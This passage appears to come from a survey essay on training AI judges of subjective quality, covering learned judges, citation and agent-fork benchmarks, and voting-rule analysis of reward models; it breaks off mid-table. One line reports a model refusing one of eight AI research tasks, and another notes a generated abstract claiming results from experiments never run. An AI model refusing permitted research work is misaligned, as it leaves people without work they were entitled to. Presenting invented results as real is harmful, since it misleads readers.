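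Part of the problem was the order of the images. Six of the nine judges were language models that can process images. When the researchers swapped the two images, these models picked the same position again, and therefore the other image, in 44 to 87 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. When a model chose the same image in both orders, it agreed with the designers 55 to 66 per cent of the time, though these may have been the easier pairs.

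Bao and colleagues ran a much larger study, inviting 112,101 authors of recent scientific preprints to take part. Language models read a description of the problem behind each participant's paper and proposed hypotheses. The participant then rated five of them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them. This produced 25,139 complete sets of ratings. On 5,000 test pairs, general-purpose reward models matched the scientists' order 47 to 55 per cent of the time.

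Language models did better when they compared two hypotheses directly (53 to 61 per cent) than when they rated each one separately (30 to 55 per cent). Their separate ratings tended to be similar and fairly good, so they did little to distinguish one hypothesis from another. Comparison seems to help machine judges as well as people, though these models' choices changed when the researchers reworded the question.

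### Judges trained for the task

Zhu and colleagues trained a small network on their own designers' choices, with inputs from a fixed image-and-text model. The network was 58.3 per cent accurate when it scored each image separately, as a Bradley–Terry model does, and 61.1 per cent accurate in a version that examined both images together. Comparing images directly can capture differences that separate scores can't express, but the gain is uncertain because the researchers chose the best of several versions using the same data on which they report its accuracy.

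Chakrabarty and colleagues learned from editing instead of voting. Expert writers had revised 1,282 machine-written paragraphs, and the researchers treated each revision as better than its original. They trained several judges on 1,000 of these pairs and tested them on 4,729 comparisons from five collections. The best averaged 74.3 per cent, but its results varied widely:

| Collection | Accuracy |
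|---|---|
| Human-written against machine-written text | 99.8% |
| Longer texts compared by experts | 80.6% |
| Drafts and revisions held back from training | 72.6% |
| Award-winning authors against students imitating them | 67.3% |
| Chatbot answers compared by the public | 51.0% |

Weighting the collections by their number of pairs lowers the average to 70.0 per cent. The 99.8 per cent score is also weak evidence of taste, because a commercial program that only detects machine-written text scored 100 per cent on the same pairs. The result for authors and their imitators is more informative, since competent human writers produced both texts.

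A further check used 100 machine-written drafts and 20 edited versions of each. Nine professional writers ranked three versions of each passage, with three writers ranking each set. The version the judge scored highest had the best average rank, 1.58, against 2.09 for a randomly chosen edit and 2.26 for the first draft. The writers and the judge agreed 66 per cent of the time. The judge's scores were a more reliable guide to the writers' preferences when the gap between them was larger. A writer preferred the higher-scoring version only 55 per cent of the time when two scores differed by no more than half a point out of ten, but 80 per cent of the time when the gap exceeded three points.

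In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model to judge stories, using more than 4,000 pairs that professional screenwriters had compared. The screenwriters had given verdicts without reasons, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasons. The researchers first trained the model on explanations for about 1,400 pairs, those where Gemini reached the screenwriters' verdict whichever story came first. They then trained it on the remaining pairs, and on extra pairs where several language models agreed, adding 1 point for a correct verdict and subtracting 1 for a wrong one. The model agreed with human judges 68 per cent of the time. Its explanations may differ from the screenwriters' own reasons, since it learned them from Gemini, and the extra pairs reflect the language models' taste.

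Bao and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on their scientists' ratings. For biology, it matched the scientists' order on 69 per cent of test pairs for novelty, 62 per cent for feasibility and 67 per cent for probability. A separate version for social science scored 64, 62 and 67 per cent on the same three measures.

| Test | General-purpose judges | Judges trained for the task |
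|---|---|---|
| Graphic design (Zhu and colleagues) | 50–54% | 61% |
| Writing, average of five collections (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | 41–64% | 74% for the best |
| Novelty of hypotheses (Bao and colleagues) | 30–61% | 64% in social science, 69% in biology |

### How often people agree

An accuracy of 61 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with one another. In the graphic-design study, the five designers were unanimous on 17 per cent of pairs, split four to one on 36 per cent and three to two on 47 per cent. This means that any two designers agreed, on average, about 58 per cent of the time.

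Zhu and colleagues suggest a much higher target for a learned judge: 74.1 per cent, the rate at which a single designer agreed with the majority. But that majority includes the designer's own vote, which raises the score. Five people tossing coins would get about 69 per cent by the same calculation. Comparing each designer only with the other four, and counting a tie as half, lowers the figure to about 60 per cent. The trained network's 61.1 per cent measures agreement with all five, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the network may already predict the group's choices about as well as another designer would.

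Agreement also depended on the criterion. Two designers agreed on about 61 per cent of pairs when judging whether the requested text appeared correctly, but on only 55 per cent for colour harmony. By the same measure, people agree on about 57 per cent of pairs when they rank sushi and 61 per cent when they rate films.

Bao and colleagues compare their model with how often two reviewers of conference papers ranked a pair of submissions in the same order, which was 61.0 per cent. Those reviewers judged finished papers, mostly in computer science, rather than machine-written hypotheses. In the survey, authors rated hypotheses based on their own papers, so almost no hypothesis was rated by a second person. The model may well be as consistent as people are, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

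### Noise or different tastes

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an experiment directly relevant to the two imagined audiences. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories. The stories in each pair came from two models made by the same company, only one of which was trained in extended reasoning. The students chose the better story on five qualities, including empathy and narrative complexity, and said which they preferred overall.

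On average, two students made the same overall choice 51.9 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Both imagined audiences would produce almost exactly this figure, so we can't tell from it whether the students were unsure or divided. The researchers argue, using several kinds of evidence, that the students valued different things.

The best evidence that readers differ consistently is how often each student chose the reasoning model's story. One chose it in 48 of the 60 pairs, and another in only 22. If all seven had shared the group's slight preference for it (55.2 per cent) and otherwise chosen at random, a count as high as 48 would be very unlikely. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from lasting differences between readers, at least over the week of the study. Readers may simply differ in how much they like short sentences, since stories with shorter sentences tended to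 win.

The researchers also fitted a formula for each student that predicted the overall choice from the choices on the five qualities. Two students seemed to rely more on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave weight to nearly all five. But each formula estimates five weights from only 60 answers, and the qualities overlap, so the estimates would vary between students even if they all valued the same things.

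For six of the seven students, choices on at least one quality closely matched their overall choices, which random clicking would not produce. But a student who picked a favourite and then credited it with every quality would produce the same match, so the match doesn't show a stable set of priorities. The students were unanimous on three pairs, which the researchers take as a sign that they could agree when one story was clearly better. Chance alone would give about one unanimous pair in 60, so three is only weak support.

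Each student judged each pair only once, so the experiment has no repeat judgments to distinguish uncertainty from settled taste. Even without new readings, the researchers could fit each student's formula to half the pairs and test it on the other half. If a student's own formula predicted their choices in that second set better than other students' formulas did, that would be good evidence of stable priorities.

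Zhu and colleagues concluded that there were no camps among their designers because the votes produced few cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random voting produces a cycle in about 21 per cent of briefs. They expected camps to produce more, but found cycles in 6 to 15 per cent. The designers agreed too often for their choices to be random, but the low number of cycles doesn't rule out two camps. If three designers always share one ranking and the other two share the opposite one, the majority always follows the three and no cycle appears.

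One result in the same study suggests lasting differences between designers. In the group that judged style, the pair that disagreed most on each of the five criteria always included the same designer, even though each criterion used different briefs. That designer may have had unusual taste or taken less care, and asking the same questions again would help distinguish the two.

### Can subjective judgement be trained?

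Subjective judgement can be trained, at least to some extent. Judges trained on people's choices of designs, texts and hypotheses predicted new choices better than guessing, and generally better than general-purpose judges did. The hypothesis judge scored 69 per cent without information about which scientist had made each rating, so the scientists' tastes must have had something in common.

A judge that gives each story one score can predict at most 60 per cent of the votes in either imagined audience, however it is trained. A judge that also knew which reader was voting could reach 100 per cent in the divided audience, but still only 60 per cent in the unsure one. The evidence that readers differ in lasting ways is therefore a reason to keep a record of who cast each vote, though how to combine the votes is a separate problem.

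A judge may also not work on people and material unlike those it learned from. The judge that learned from expert edits was close to chance at predicting the public's votes. In the psychological-depth study, the researchers tuned a group of language models to match readers' ratings of an older set of stories, and the group did this fairly well (a correlation of 0.64). On the new stories, it favoured the reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs, while the students gave that model only 55.2 per cent of their votes. The older stories varied widely in quality, while the new ones were much closer. A magazine choosing among good submissions faces the same difficulty, so it should test a judge on pairs of similar quality before relying on it.

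Even an accurate judge may learn preferences that its owner doesn't want. Bao and colleagues found that scientists' willingness to adopt a hypothesis depended much more on how probable it seemed than on how novel it was. They were also more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. A judge trained on which hypotheses they would adopt might predict their choices well and still steer a system away from originality. Training it on novelty ratings instead would avoid some of this caution, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give novelty.

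Bao and colleagues add that communities of experts keep revising what counts as novel or plausible. A model can learn experts' current taste from their past ratings, but those ratings don't contain the arguments and discoveries that will change that taste. The magazine will therefore need to collect new comparisons as its readers' tastes change.

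## Learning to judge quality from later outcomes

The judges in the previous section learned from what people thought of a design, story or hypothesis when they saw it. Another method is to wait until one choice turns out better than another, then train a judge to predict the result from what people knew when they chose. This method applies the account of taste as foresight. It doesn't need a panel of raters, because citation databases and software test logs already contain millions of results. The main experiments so far used single language models and agents, not self-organising systems.

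### Citations as the outcome

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, which it measures by citations. The paper treats citations as a research community's joint verdict, much as Hume treated the joint verdict of good critics as the standard of taste. Its method, reinforcement learning from community feedback, trains a judge to predict that verdict, then uses the judge to reward a model that proposes ideas.

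They started with 2.1 million preprints published up to 2024. Raw citation counts would have taught a judge to favour older papers and larger fields, so they paired papers from the same narrow subject category and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the higher citation count was far enough above the lower:

$$c_{\text{hi}}-c_{\text{lo}}\ge 8\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{c_{\text{hi}}-c_{\text{lo}}}{c_{\text{hi}}}\ge 0.3$$

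Papers with 30 and 20 citations make a valid pair, but papers with 100 and 80 don't, because the gap is only 20 per cent of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83 per cent of them in physics.

The judge, Scientific Judge, is a language model that reads both titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasons in writing and names the paper it expects to have more citations. During training it makes eight attempts at each pair and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training method compares each reward *r* with the others for the same pair:

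$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight attempts are right, each right one gets a value of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. Nobody supplies the reasoning, so the judge can learn any line of reasoning that leads to the right answer.

For the main test, Tong and colleagues required the citation counts of the two papers in each pair to differ by at least 32 and by at least half the higher count. They showed each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the judge was right both times, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The table gives the results for their largest Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters.

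| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the main collection | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints, a field absent from training | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The judge clearly learned something that carries over to new papers, but it transferred less well between fields. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent on physics, while the version also trained on physics papers reached 81.2 per cent. GPT-5.4, without special training, scored 81.6 per cent on the main test, so the trained judge's lead of about one point could be due to chance.

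The peer-review test was also easier than it sounds, because it used only papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's scores. For the 2025 papers, Tong and colleagues used citation counts from July 2026, when the papers were between about 7 and 19 months old. Those counts measure only early attention, which may be a poor guide to long-term impact.

### Turning the judge into a reward

Tong and colleagues next trained Scientific Thinker, a model that reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up study. It writes eight proposals for each paper, and Scientific Judge compares every proposal with the other seven. The reward is the share of those comparisons that the proposal wins:

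$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s(o_i,o_j)$$

Here *G* is the number of proposals, and *s* is 1 if proposal $o_i$ beats $o_j$ and 0 otherwise. A proposal that wins five of its seven comparisons gets about 0.71.

Three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) compared ideas the model proposed before and after training, and voted on which would have more impact. The larger of two trained versions won 81.5 per cent of the votes against the untrained model, and 83.0 per cent when the starting papers came from later in 2025. But a version rewarded by an ordinary language model, with no training on citations, won 73.0 and 70.5 per cent respectively, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what Scientific Judge had learned from citations.

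Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no person judged the ideas in this comparison and that nobody carried them out. The three models' majority vote did pick the more cited paper in 84.4 per cent of the pairs from the main test, but those were real papers about completed work, whereas Scientific Thinker writes an abstract for a study that doesn't exist. One winning abstract claims that its method gave better results on mathematics and programming problems, although nobody had run the experiments. The untrained model's abstract made similar claims, so the judges were partly comparing invented results.

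The voting models were told to predict which paper would have the higher citation count. In the same example, one of Gemini's reasons for its vote was that the winning idea was "better-branded". A good name may well attract citations, but few scientists would say it makes an idea better. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how research agents choose experiments, notes that judgements of an idea can change once somebody carries it out.

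### Decisions in recorded runs

An AI agent can finish many tasks in hours, and developers often have agents attempt the same task several times. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) use records of such attempts to test judgement. They look for forks, points where an agent could have gone in either of two directions and one led to a better result.

Parallel forks come from two attempts at the same task that diverge at some decision, after which one succeeds and the other fails. Detour forks come from a single run in which the agent tries one approach, sees it fail and completes the task another way. The records cover 2,677 attempts at software tasks and 1,132 runs on AI research tasks.

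In one research task, the agent had to repair a language model whose word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word, were corrupt. One attempt retrained the embeddings, and another searched for a factor to rescale them by. Retraining reduced the model's error to 7.38, but rescaling reduced it only to 10.15. A model that takes the test reads only the task, the record up to the decision and a neutral description of each direction. Here the record stops just after the agent notices that the embeddings are unusually small, which makes rescaling tempting.

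GPT-5.6 Sol proposed 4,657 forks and rejected most of them itself under strict instructions. Four other models then checked the rest. Pan and colleagues kept 502 forks after discarding those where all four models could identify the better direction from the descriptions alone, or where any of the four disagreed with the label after reading the full record.

For each fork, let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the evidence from the two directions, such as test results, and let *U* convert that evidence into a number. The correct answer *y* is the direction with the higher number, and a model's taste score is the share of the *N* forks on which its choice *π*(*x*) is correct:

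$$y=\arg\max_{i\in\{1,2\}}U(E_i),\qquad \hat T(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_n)=y_n]$$

As in the citation tests, a choice counts only if it is right in both orders, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The overall score in the table weights software and research equally.

| Model | Overall | Decisive fact already in the record | Evidence appears only after more work |
|---|---|---|---|
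| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 79.7% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.5% | 75.9% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4.5 | 54.6% | 67.1% | 36.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 45.3% | 64.6% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 36.6% | 49.4% | 15.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 46.9% | 62.3% | 21.0% |

The last two columns come from GPT-5.5, which was given the right answers and estimated how far ahead an observer would have had to look to justify them. Nearly a third of the forks had a decisive fact already in the record, so those forks test attention more than foresight. On forks where the evidence came only with further work, the models did no better than guessing. Pan and colleagues gave two models more time to reason, which barely helped.

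These scores don't measure how often agents choose well in ordinary work, because the forks are unusually hard. Every detour fork records a choice that an agent got wrong at first, and the filter removed forks where the better direction was obvious. Among parallel software forks, the four checking models picked the better direction from the descriptions alone 76 to 86 per cent of the time before filtering and 35 to 64 per cent afterwards.

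### Training a model on the forks

Pan and colleagues tested whether a model with 27 billion parameters could learn from the 390 software forks. They gave one copy of the model the right answer and had it write reasoning that led to it. Another copy learned to reproduce this reasoning without seeing the answer. Accuracy on forks from tasks not used in training rose from 30.0 to 47.9 per cent.

They then turned the student's choices into advice for a separate agent that attempted 41 software tasks. The agent's success rate was 14.6 per cent without advice, 33.7 per cent with the student's advice and 39.0 per cent with advice that was always correct.

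The improvement on new forks is good evidence that training helped, but the advice experiment is harder to interpret. Each piece of advice concerned a fork that Pan and colleagues had found in earlier runs of the same task, so the agent learned where earlier attempts had gone wrong as well as which way to go. An agent facing a new task wouldn't know where those forks were. Giving the agent the untrained model's advice on the same forks would show how much of the gain came from better judgement.

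### Luck, fashion and fame

A better outcome is only indirect evidence of a better choice. Suppose two equally good papers each have one citation, and each new citation goes to either paper with a probability equal to that paper's current share of the total. In the long run, one paper will have at least twice as many citations as the other in two cases out of three. Researchers call this cumulative advantage, and *SciImpact* (2026) describes how models of citation growth came to include it.

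Luck of this kind limits how accurate a judge can be, but the judge doesn't necessarily learn anything false from it. When luck decides a pair and leaves no trace in the abstracts, even a perfect judge can only guess, and will be wrong about half the time. Scientific Judge was right on 83 per cent of the 2025 pairs, so such luck can have decided at most about a third of them.

Fashion and fame are more serious problems because a judge can learn to predict them. An abstract shows whether a paper is on a popular subject, and papers on popular subjects have more people who might cite them. Scientific Judge doesn't see authors' names, but it might recognise the kind of work that well-known laboratories do. *MIRAI* (2026) describes earlier programs that predicted citations from authorship and publication venue as well as content.

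Tong and colleagues tested for these influences with two sets of paper pairs. In 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same quarter and subject category. In another 245 pairs, the titles and abstracts were closely related in meaning. Training improved the two main judges by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these sets, so they had learned more than which scientists and topics get cited. Still, one of a scientist's two papers may have a famous co-author or use a more fashionable method. Tong and colleagues concede that their controls can't remove every bias.

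Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) include reputation directly in the label. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* scores papers on seven qualities. Citations make up 29.5 per cent of the score, the journal's prestige 15.3 per cent, and the size and international spread of the team 10.1 per cent. An excellent paper by one person in a minor journal therefore starts at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues based these weights on how well each quality helped to predict citations or journal prestige, so the score partly measures how well a paper fits the existing system of rewards.

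Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, argue that citations reflect visibility, prestige and networks more than quality, and arrive years late. They asked eight language models to choose between a next step that a paper's authors had recommended and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. The models consistently chose the authors' suggestion in 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of 80 pairs. This test avoids the wait for citations, but an author's plan may be a poor one, so Trehan and Chopra don't treat it as the correct answer. Their test therefore describes a model's preferences without showing whether they are good.

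Benchmark results are less exposed to reputation, because a famous author can't raise a score directly. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembles 11,488 pairs of ideas and labels each pair by which idea performed better on a benchmark. However, the labels leave out any merit that the benchmark doesn't measure.

### Good choices with bad outcomes

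Suppose one direction succeeds 70 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. If an agent tries each once, only the better direction succeeds in 42 per cent of cases, and only the worse one in 12 per cent. Parallel forks include only cases where the results differ, so the worse direction would get the winning label in 12 out of every 54 forks, or 22 per cent. A judge that always chose the better direction would therefore score 78 per cent.

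Pan and colleagues try to avoid this by rejecting forks where luck, a crash or poor execution explains the difference. They also had two people review 100 forks, including some the filters had rejected. Of the reviewers' 172 clear verdicts, 170 agreed with the labels. But the reviewers had already seen how each direction turned out, so the agreement doesn't show that anyone could have recognised the better choice at the time.

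Running each direction many times from the same point would separate good choices from lucky ones, but studies often omit this because of the cost. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reports results from one run of each idea, and notes that random variation in training may explain some of the measured differences. It is therefore unclear how well even a perfect forecaster could have done.

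Often there is no record of how the alternative would have turned out. The main advantage of parallel forks is that they provide one. Detour forks give a less equal comparison, because the agent tried the second approach after learning from the failure of the first. Citations are weaker still, because they show how two published papers fared but not what the same scientists would have achieved by spending the year on another problem. Abandoned ideas don't appear in the data, so Scientific Judge learned only from ideas that somebody thought worth finishing.

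*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) judges a model's choice of experiments by their results. The model proposes experiments on a fixed problem, and a separate coding agent runs them and reports the results. The same agent ran experiments for 24 human experts, under the same limit of 40 hours on one processor. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused one of the eight AI research tasks. On the other seven, it reached comparable scores about 2.3 times as fast as the best expert attempts, though the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

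This looks much better than the results on recorded forks, but Pan and colleagues didn't test Opus 5.5, and the tasks differ. In TasteVal, a model sees the result of each experiment before it designs the next, so it can recover from a bad choice. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick, clear scores. When agents in *rTaste* had to rank five of their own proposed experiments before running any, there was no evidence that their top choice was better than the first one they had written.

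### Which qualities have a later test

Outcomes are most useful when they arrive soon and someone can try both options. Choosing experiments on a fixed research problem meets these conditions well. Simulated self-organising systems could meet them too, because a designer can save a state, change one rule and run both versions many times, though someone still has to decide which result is better. Choosing the research problem itself is harder to test. Citations are slow and biased, but researchers can compare them with other signs of use that *SciImpact* covers, such as patents, policy documents and the adoption of software or data.

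Maintainable code is also a good candidate. Pan and colleagues note that a clean program and a hasty one may pass the same tests today, while the clean one makes every later change easier. Their labels come from tests and scores at the end of a task, so they don't capture this difference. In one fork, the losing version passed along a whole block of login settings instead of copying five fields from it. It failed because a hidden test required an exact match, which may have little to do with how easy the code is to maintain. A better experiment would have programmers make the same later changes to both versions, and record how long the changes take and what breaks.

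Some valuable research, such as work on the risks of future AI systems, has no outcome that anyone can check in time. For this work, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) relied on expert opinion instead in *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?* They had experienced researchers discuss their disagreements before giving final scores, and estimated that people would agree with the resulting choices 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those choices 60 per cent of the time.

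The method works least well for artistic quality. A comic story that delights its first readers has already succeeded, even if nobody laughs at it ten years later. Long survival is some evidence of merit, but publishers, schools and translators affect which works survive. The magazine could train a judge on which of its old stories people still read, but it would have to separate the stories' appeal from the promotion they received. For new stories, it could do this by choosing its cover stories at random. Over several years, that would show which stories keep their readers without special treatment, though the editor may still value one that loses them.

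## Combining judges who disagree

An editor and her readers may each judge consistently and still want different stories. A system that learns from all of them needs a rule for combining their choices into one decision. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences, have compared such rules since the eighteenth century, mostly for elections. Their proofs apply to anything people can compare in pairs, including simulated creatures. But the experiments in this section used film rankings and single language models, not self-organising systems.

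### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers who fit one reward model to many people's comparisons have chosen a voting rule, often without meaning to. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that under certain conditions the model ranks options exactly as a Borda count does. A Borda count gives an option one point for every rival that a voter places below it, so with three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none.

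*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third.

| Colour | Points from the two | Points from the three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Blue | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people put blue first. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same votes gives red a score of about 1.55, blue 1.24 and green 0. It predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, but only 40 per cent do.

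The error arises because each colour has a single score that must fit all its comparisons at once. With one pair, training pushes the predicted share of votes toward the actual share. With several, it stops when the errors for each option *y* cancel out across its rivals *z*:

$$\sum_{z}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_y-r_z)}}-P(y\succ z)\right]=0$$

Here *r* is the fitted reward, and *P* is the actual share of people who prefer *y* to *z*. An option's total predicted wins must therefore equal its total actual wins, which are its Borda score. Since predicted wins rise with *r*, the option with the higher Borda score also gets the higher reward.

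The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that every option is compared against the same mix of rivals, and that the model can give each option any score. Real reward models share their weights across all texts, which can lead to worse rankings. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response below another even when everyone prefers the first.

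Choosing red may be reasonable, since nobody ranks it last and the three who prefer blue may like red almost as much. But a rule that rewards broad acceptability can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some judges love and others strongly dislike. This is a serious drawback for a magazine that wants original stories.

The Borda result also depends on what else is on the list. Without green, blue beats red three votes to two, although no judge has changed their mind. A language model generates its own list of candidates, often with many near-copies, so chance in sampling can change the winner. One remedy is to give less weight to drafts with many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide which drafts count as close. Many developers instead keep only the majority's verdict on each pair before training. Blue then wins, but the training data no longer show whether the majority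 was narrow or unanimous.

### When majorities go round in a circle

Blue is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every rival in a head-to-head vote. The term comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who found that there may be no such option. Suppose three critics rank three works:

| Critic | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ghost story | Satire | Memoir |
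| Bob | Satire | Memoir | Ghost story |
| Carla | Memoir | Ghost story | Satire |

Ana and Carla prefer the ghost story to the satire, Ana and Bob prefer the satire to the memoir, and Bob and Carla prefer the memoir to the ghost story. Each critic is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a Condorcet cycle. The Borda count gives each work three points, so they tie. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that in a real training run, chance would probably give one option a slightly higher reward, and the system would then favour it for no good reason.

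*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, a reward can agree with the majority on every pair exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. The colours have no cycle, so such a reward exists, but Bradley–Terry training doesn't find it. Liu and colleagues also prove that with three or more judges, cycles become almost certain as the list of options grows.

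Their proof assumes that each judge's ranking is partly random and that no option is overwhelmingly more attractive than the rest. People with shared standards may produce fewer cycles, and the graphic designers in the study by Zhu and colleagues produced fewer than random voting would. A cycle among poor drafts does no harm if one good draft beats them all. Under the proof's assumptions, such a winner becomes less likely as the list grows, but slowly. With three judges, making the list a hundred times as long makes a winner about a tenth as likely.

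### A lottery that no rival beats

A system doesn't have to choose the same work every time. A lottery gives each option a probability, and a maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats on average. Write *M*(*x*, *y*) for the share of people who prefer *x* to *y* minus the share who prefer *y* to *x*. A lottery *p* is maximal if

$$\sum_x p(x)\,M(x,y)\ge 0\quad\text{for every option } y$$

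In the critics' cycle, every margin is one third in one direction or the other. Let *g*, *s* and *m* be the probabilities of the ghost story, the satire and the memoir. Against the ghost story, the memoir wins and the satire loses, so *m* must be at least as large as *s*. The other two comparisons require that *g* be at least *m* and *s* at least *g*:

$$m\ge s,\quad g\ge m,\quad s\ge g\quad\Rightarrow\quad g=s=m=\tfrac13$$

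With the colours, the maximal lottery always chooses blue, because any chance of red or green would lose to it.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model toward such a lottery. Two policies answer the same request, and a preference model, which reads both answers together, predicts which one people would prefer. Each policy learns to win more of these comparisons. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can win more often by changing only its own behaviour. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium matches a maximal lottery. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving far from the original model, which keeps it from reaching the lottery exactly.

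This method handles cycles well, but it offers less variety than the word "lottery" suggests. Liu and colleagues prove that the policy mixes its answers only when there is no Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. So if 51 per cent of readers prefer satire to ghost stories, the magazine will print only satire.

### What votes leave out

A comparison records which story a reader prefers but not how strongly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can cost. They give each reader a satisfaction *u* between 0 and 1 for each option, and assume that readers choose as follows:

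$$P(x\succ y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

The number *β* determines how reliably readers choose the story they like better. If *β* is 5, a reader whose satisfaction with two stories differs by 1 picks the one they like better about 99 per cent of the time. If the difference is 0.1, they do so about 62 per cent of the time.

Suppose four readers in ten would love the ghost story (1) and get nothing from the satire (0). The other six would moderately enjoy the satire (0.5) and get nothing from the ghost story (0). The satire wins about 56 per cent of the votes, but its average satisfaction is only 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the ghost story. The same votes could come from an audience in which every reader prefers the satire by about 0.05, in which case the satire would be the right choice. If each reader votes once, no rule can distinguish the two audiences.

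Distortion is the best possible average satisfaction divided by the average that a rule achieves, for whichever audience makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 would mean that nothing is ever lost. Gölz and colleagues prove the following bounds, which are approximate and apply when *β* is large:

| Rule | Free to choose any option | Must stay close to an original model |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, with one comparison per person | At least *β*/2 | At least *β*/2 |
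| Bradley–Terry reward (Borda) | At least *β*, at most a multiple of *β*² | At least exponential in *β*, sometimes unlimited |
| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | *β*/2 | *β*/2 |

When *β* is 5, the exact minimum for any rule is about 2.5, so no rule can guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the best possible average. The loss grows as readers become more decisive, because their votes then reflect less of how strongly they feel. A reader who barely prefers the satire will sometimes vote for the ghost story, so the share of votes partly reflects the strength of the preference.

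Maximal lotteries have the best worst-case guarantee available, but that doesn't show which rule would better satisfy an ordinary audience. In the example above, both rules choose the satire and lose the same amount.

Better questions could reduce the loss. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how tastes vary, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the kinds of reader and how common each is. The time a person takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

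### Shares instead of winners

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want each option's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise votes don't reveal that share, but they do limit it. Everyone who ranks an option first also prefers it in every comparison, so the share can't exceed the option's worst result. The method sets each probability in proportion to this limit:

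$$u_i=\min_{j\ne i}P(i\succ j),\qquad \pi(i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_k u_k}$$

Red's worst pairwise result is 40 per cent, against blue. Blue's is 60 per cent, against either rival, and green's is zero, against red. The system therefore chooses blue 60 per cent of the time and red 40 per cent. This matches the shares of first choices exactly, though the match is usually rougher. With *M* options, no method that uses only pairwise votes can guarantee every option more than 2/*M* of its fair share in all populations.

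A proportional method cannot guarantee that it will choose a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. That guarantee would require choosing blue every time, which would leave red's supporters with nothing. Kim and colleagues measured the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The win rate is how often people would prefer the method's choice to a film picked at random, and the last column shows how much of its fair share the worst-served film received.

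| Method | Win rate | Worst-served film's part of its fair share |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward | 77.8% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0% |
| Proportional method | 59.9% | 48.7% |

The proportional method is therefore only about ten points better than random choice. Adjusting one of its settings raises the win rate to 77.8 per cent, but the worst-served film's share then falls back to zero. The fair share counts only first choices, so a film that everyone ranks second has a fair share of zero. The method may still choose that film often, because the film can do well in every pairwise comparison.

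### Drafting and revising in turn

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), the two players move one after the other. The Leader writes an answer, and the Follower reads it and writes one that people should prefer. Because the Follower replies, the Leader's best choice is the option with the highest worst-case result, which is the option with the largest *u* in the proportional method.

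The methods can give completely different answers. Suppose 40 of 100 readers rank the three works as Ana does, 35 as Bob does and 25 as Carla does. The majority's preferences still form a cycle. The table shows how often each method would print each work.

| Method | Ghost story | Satire | Memoir |
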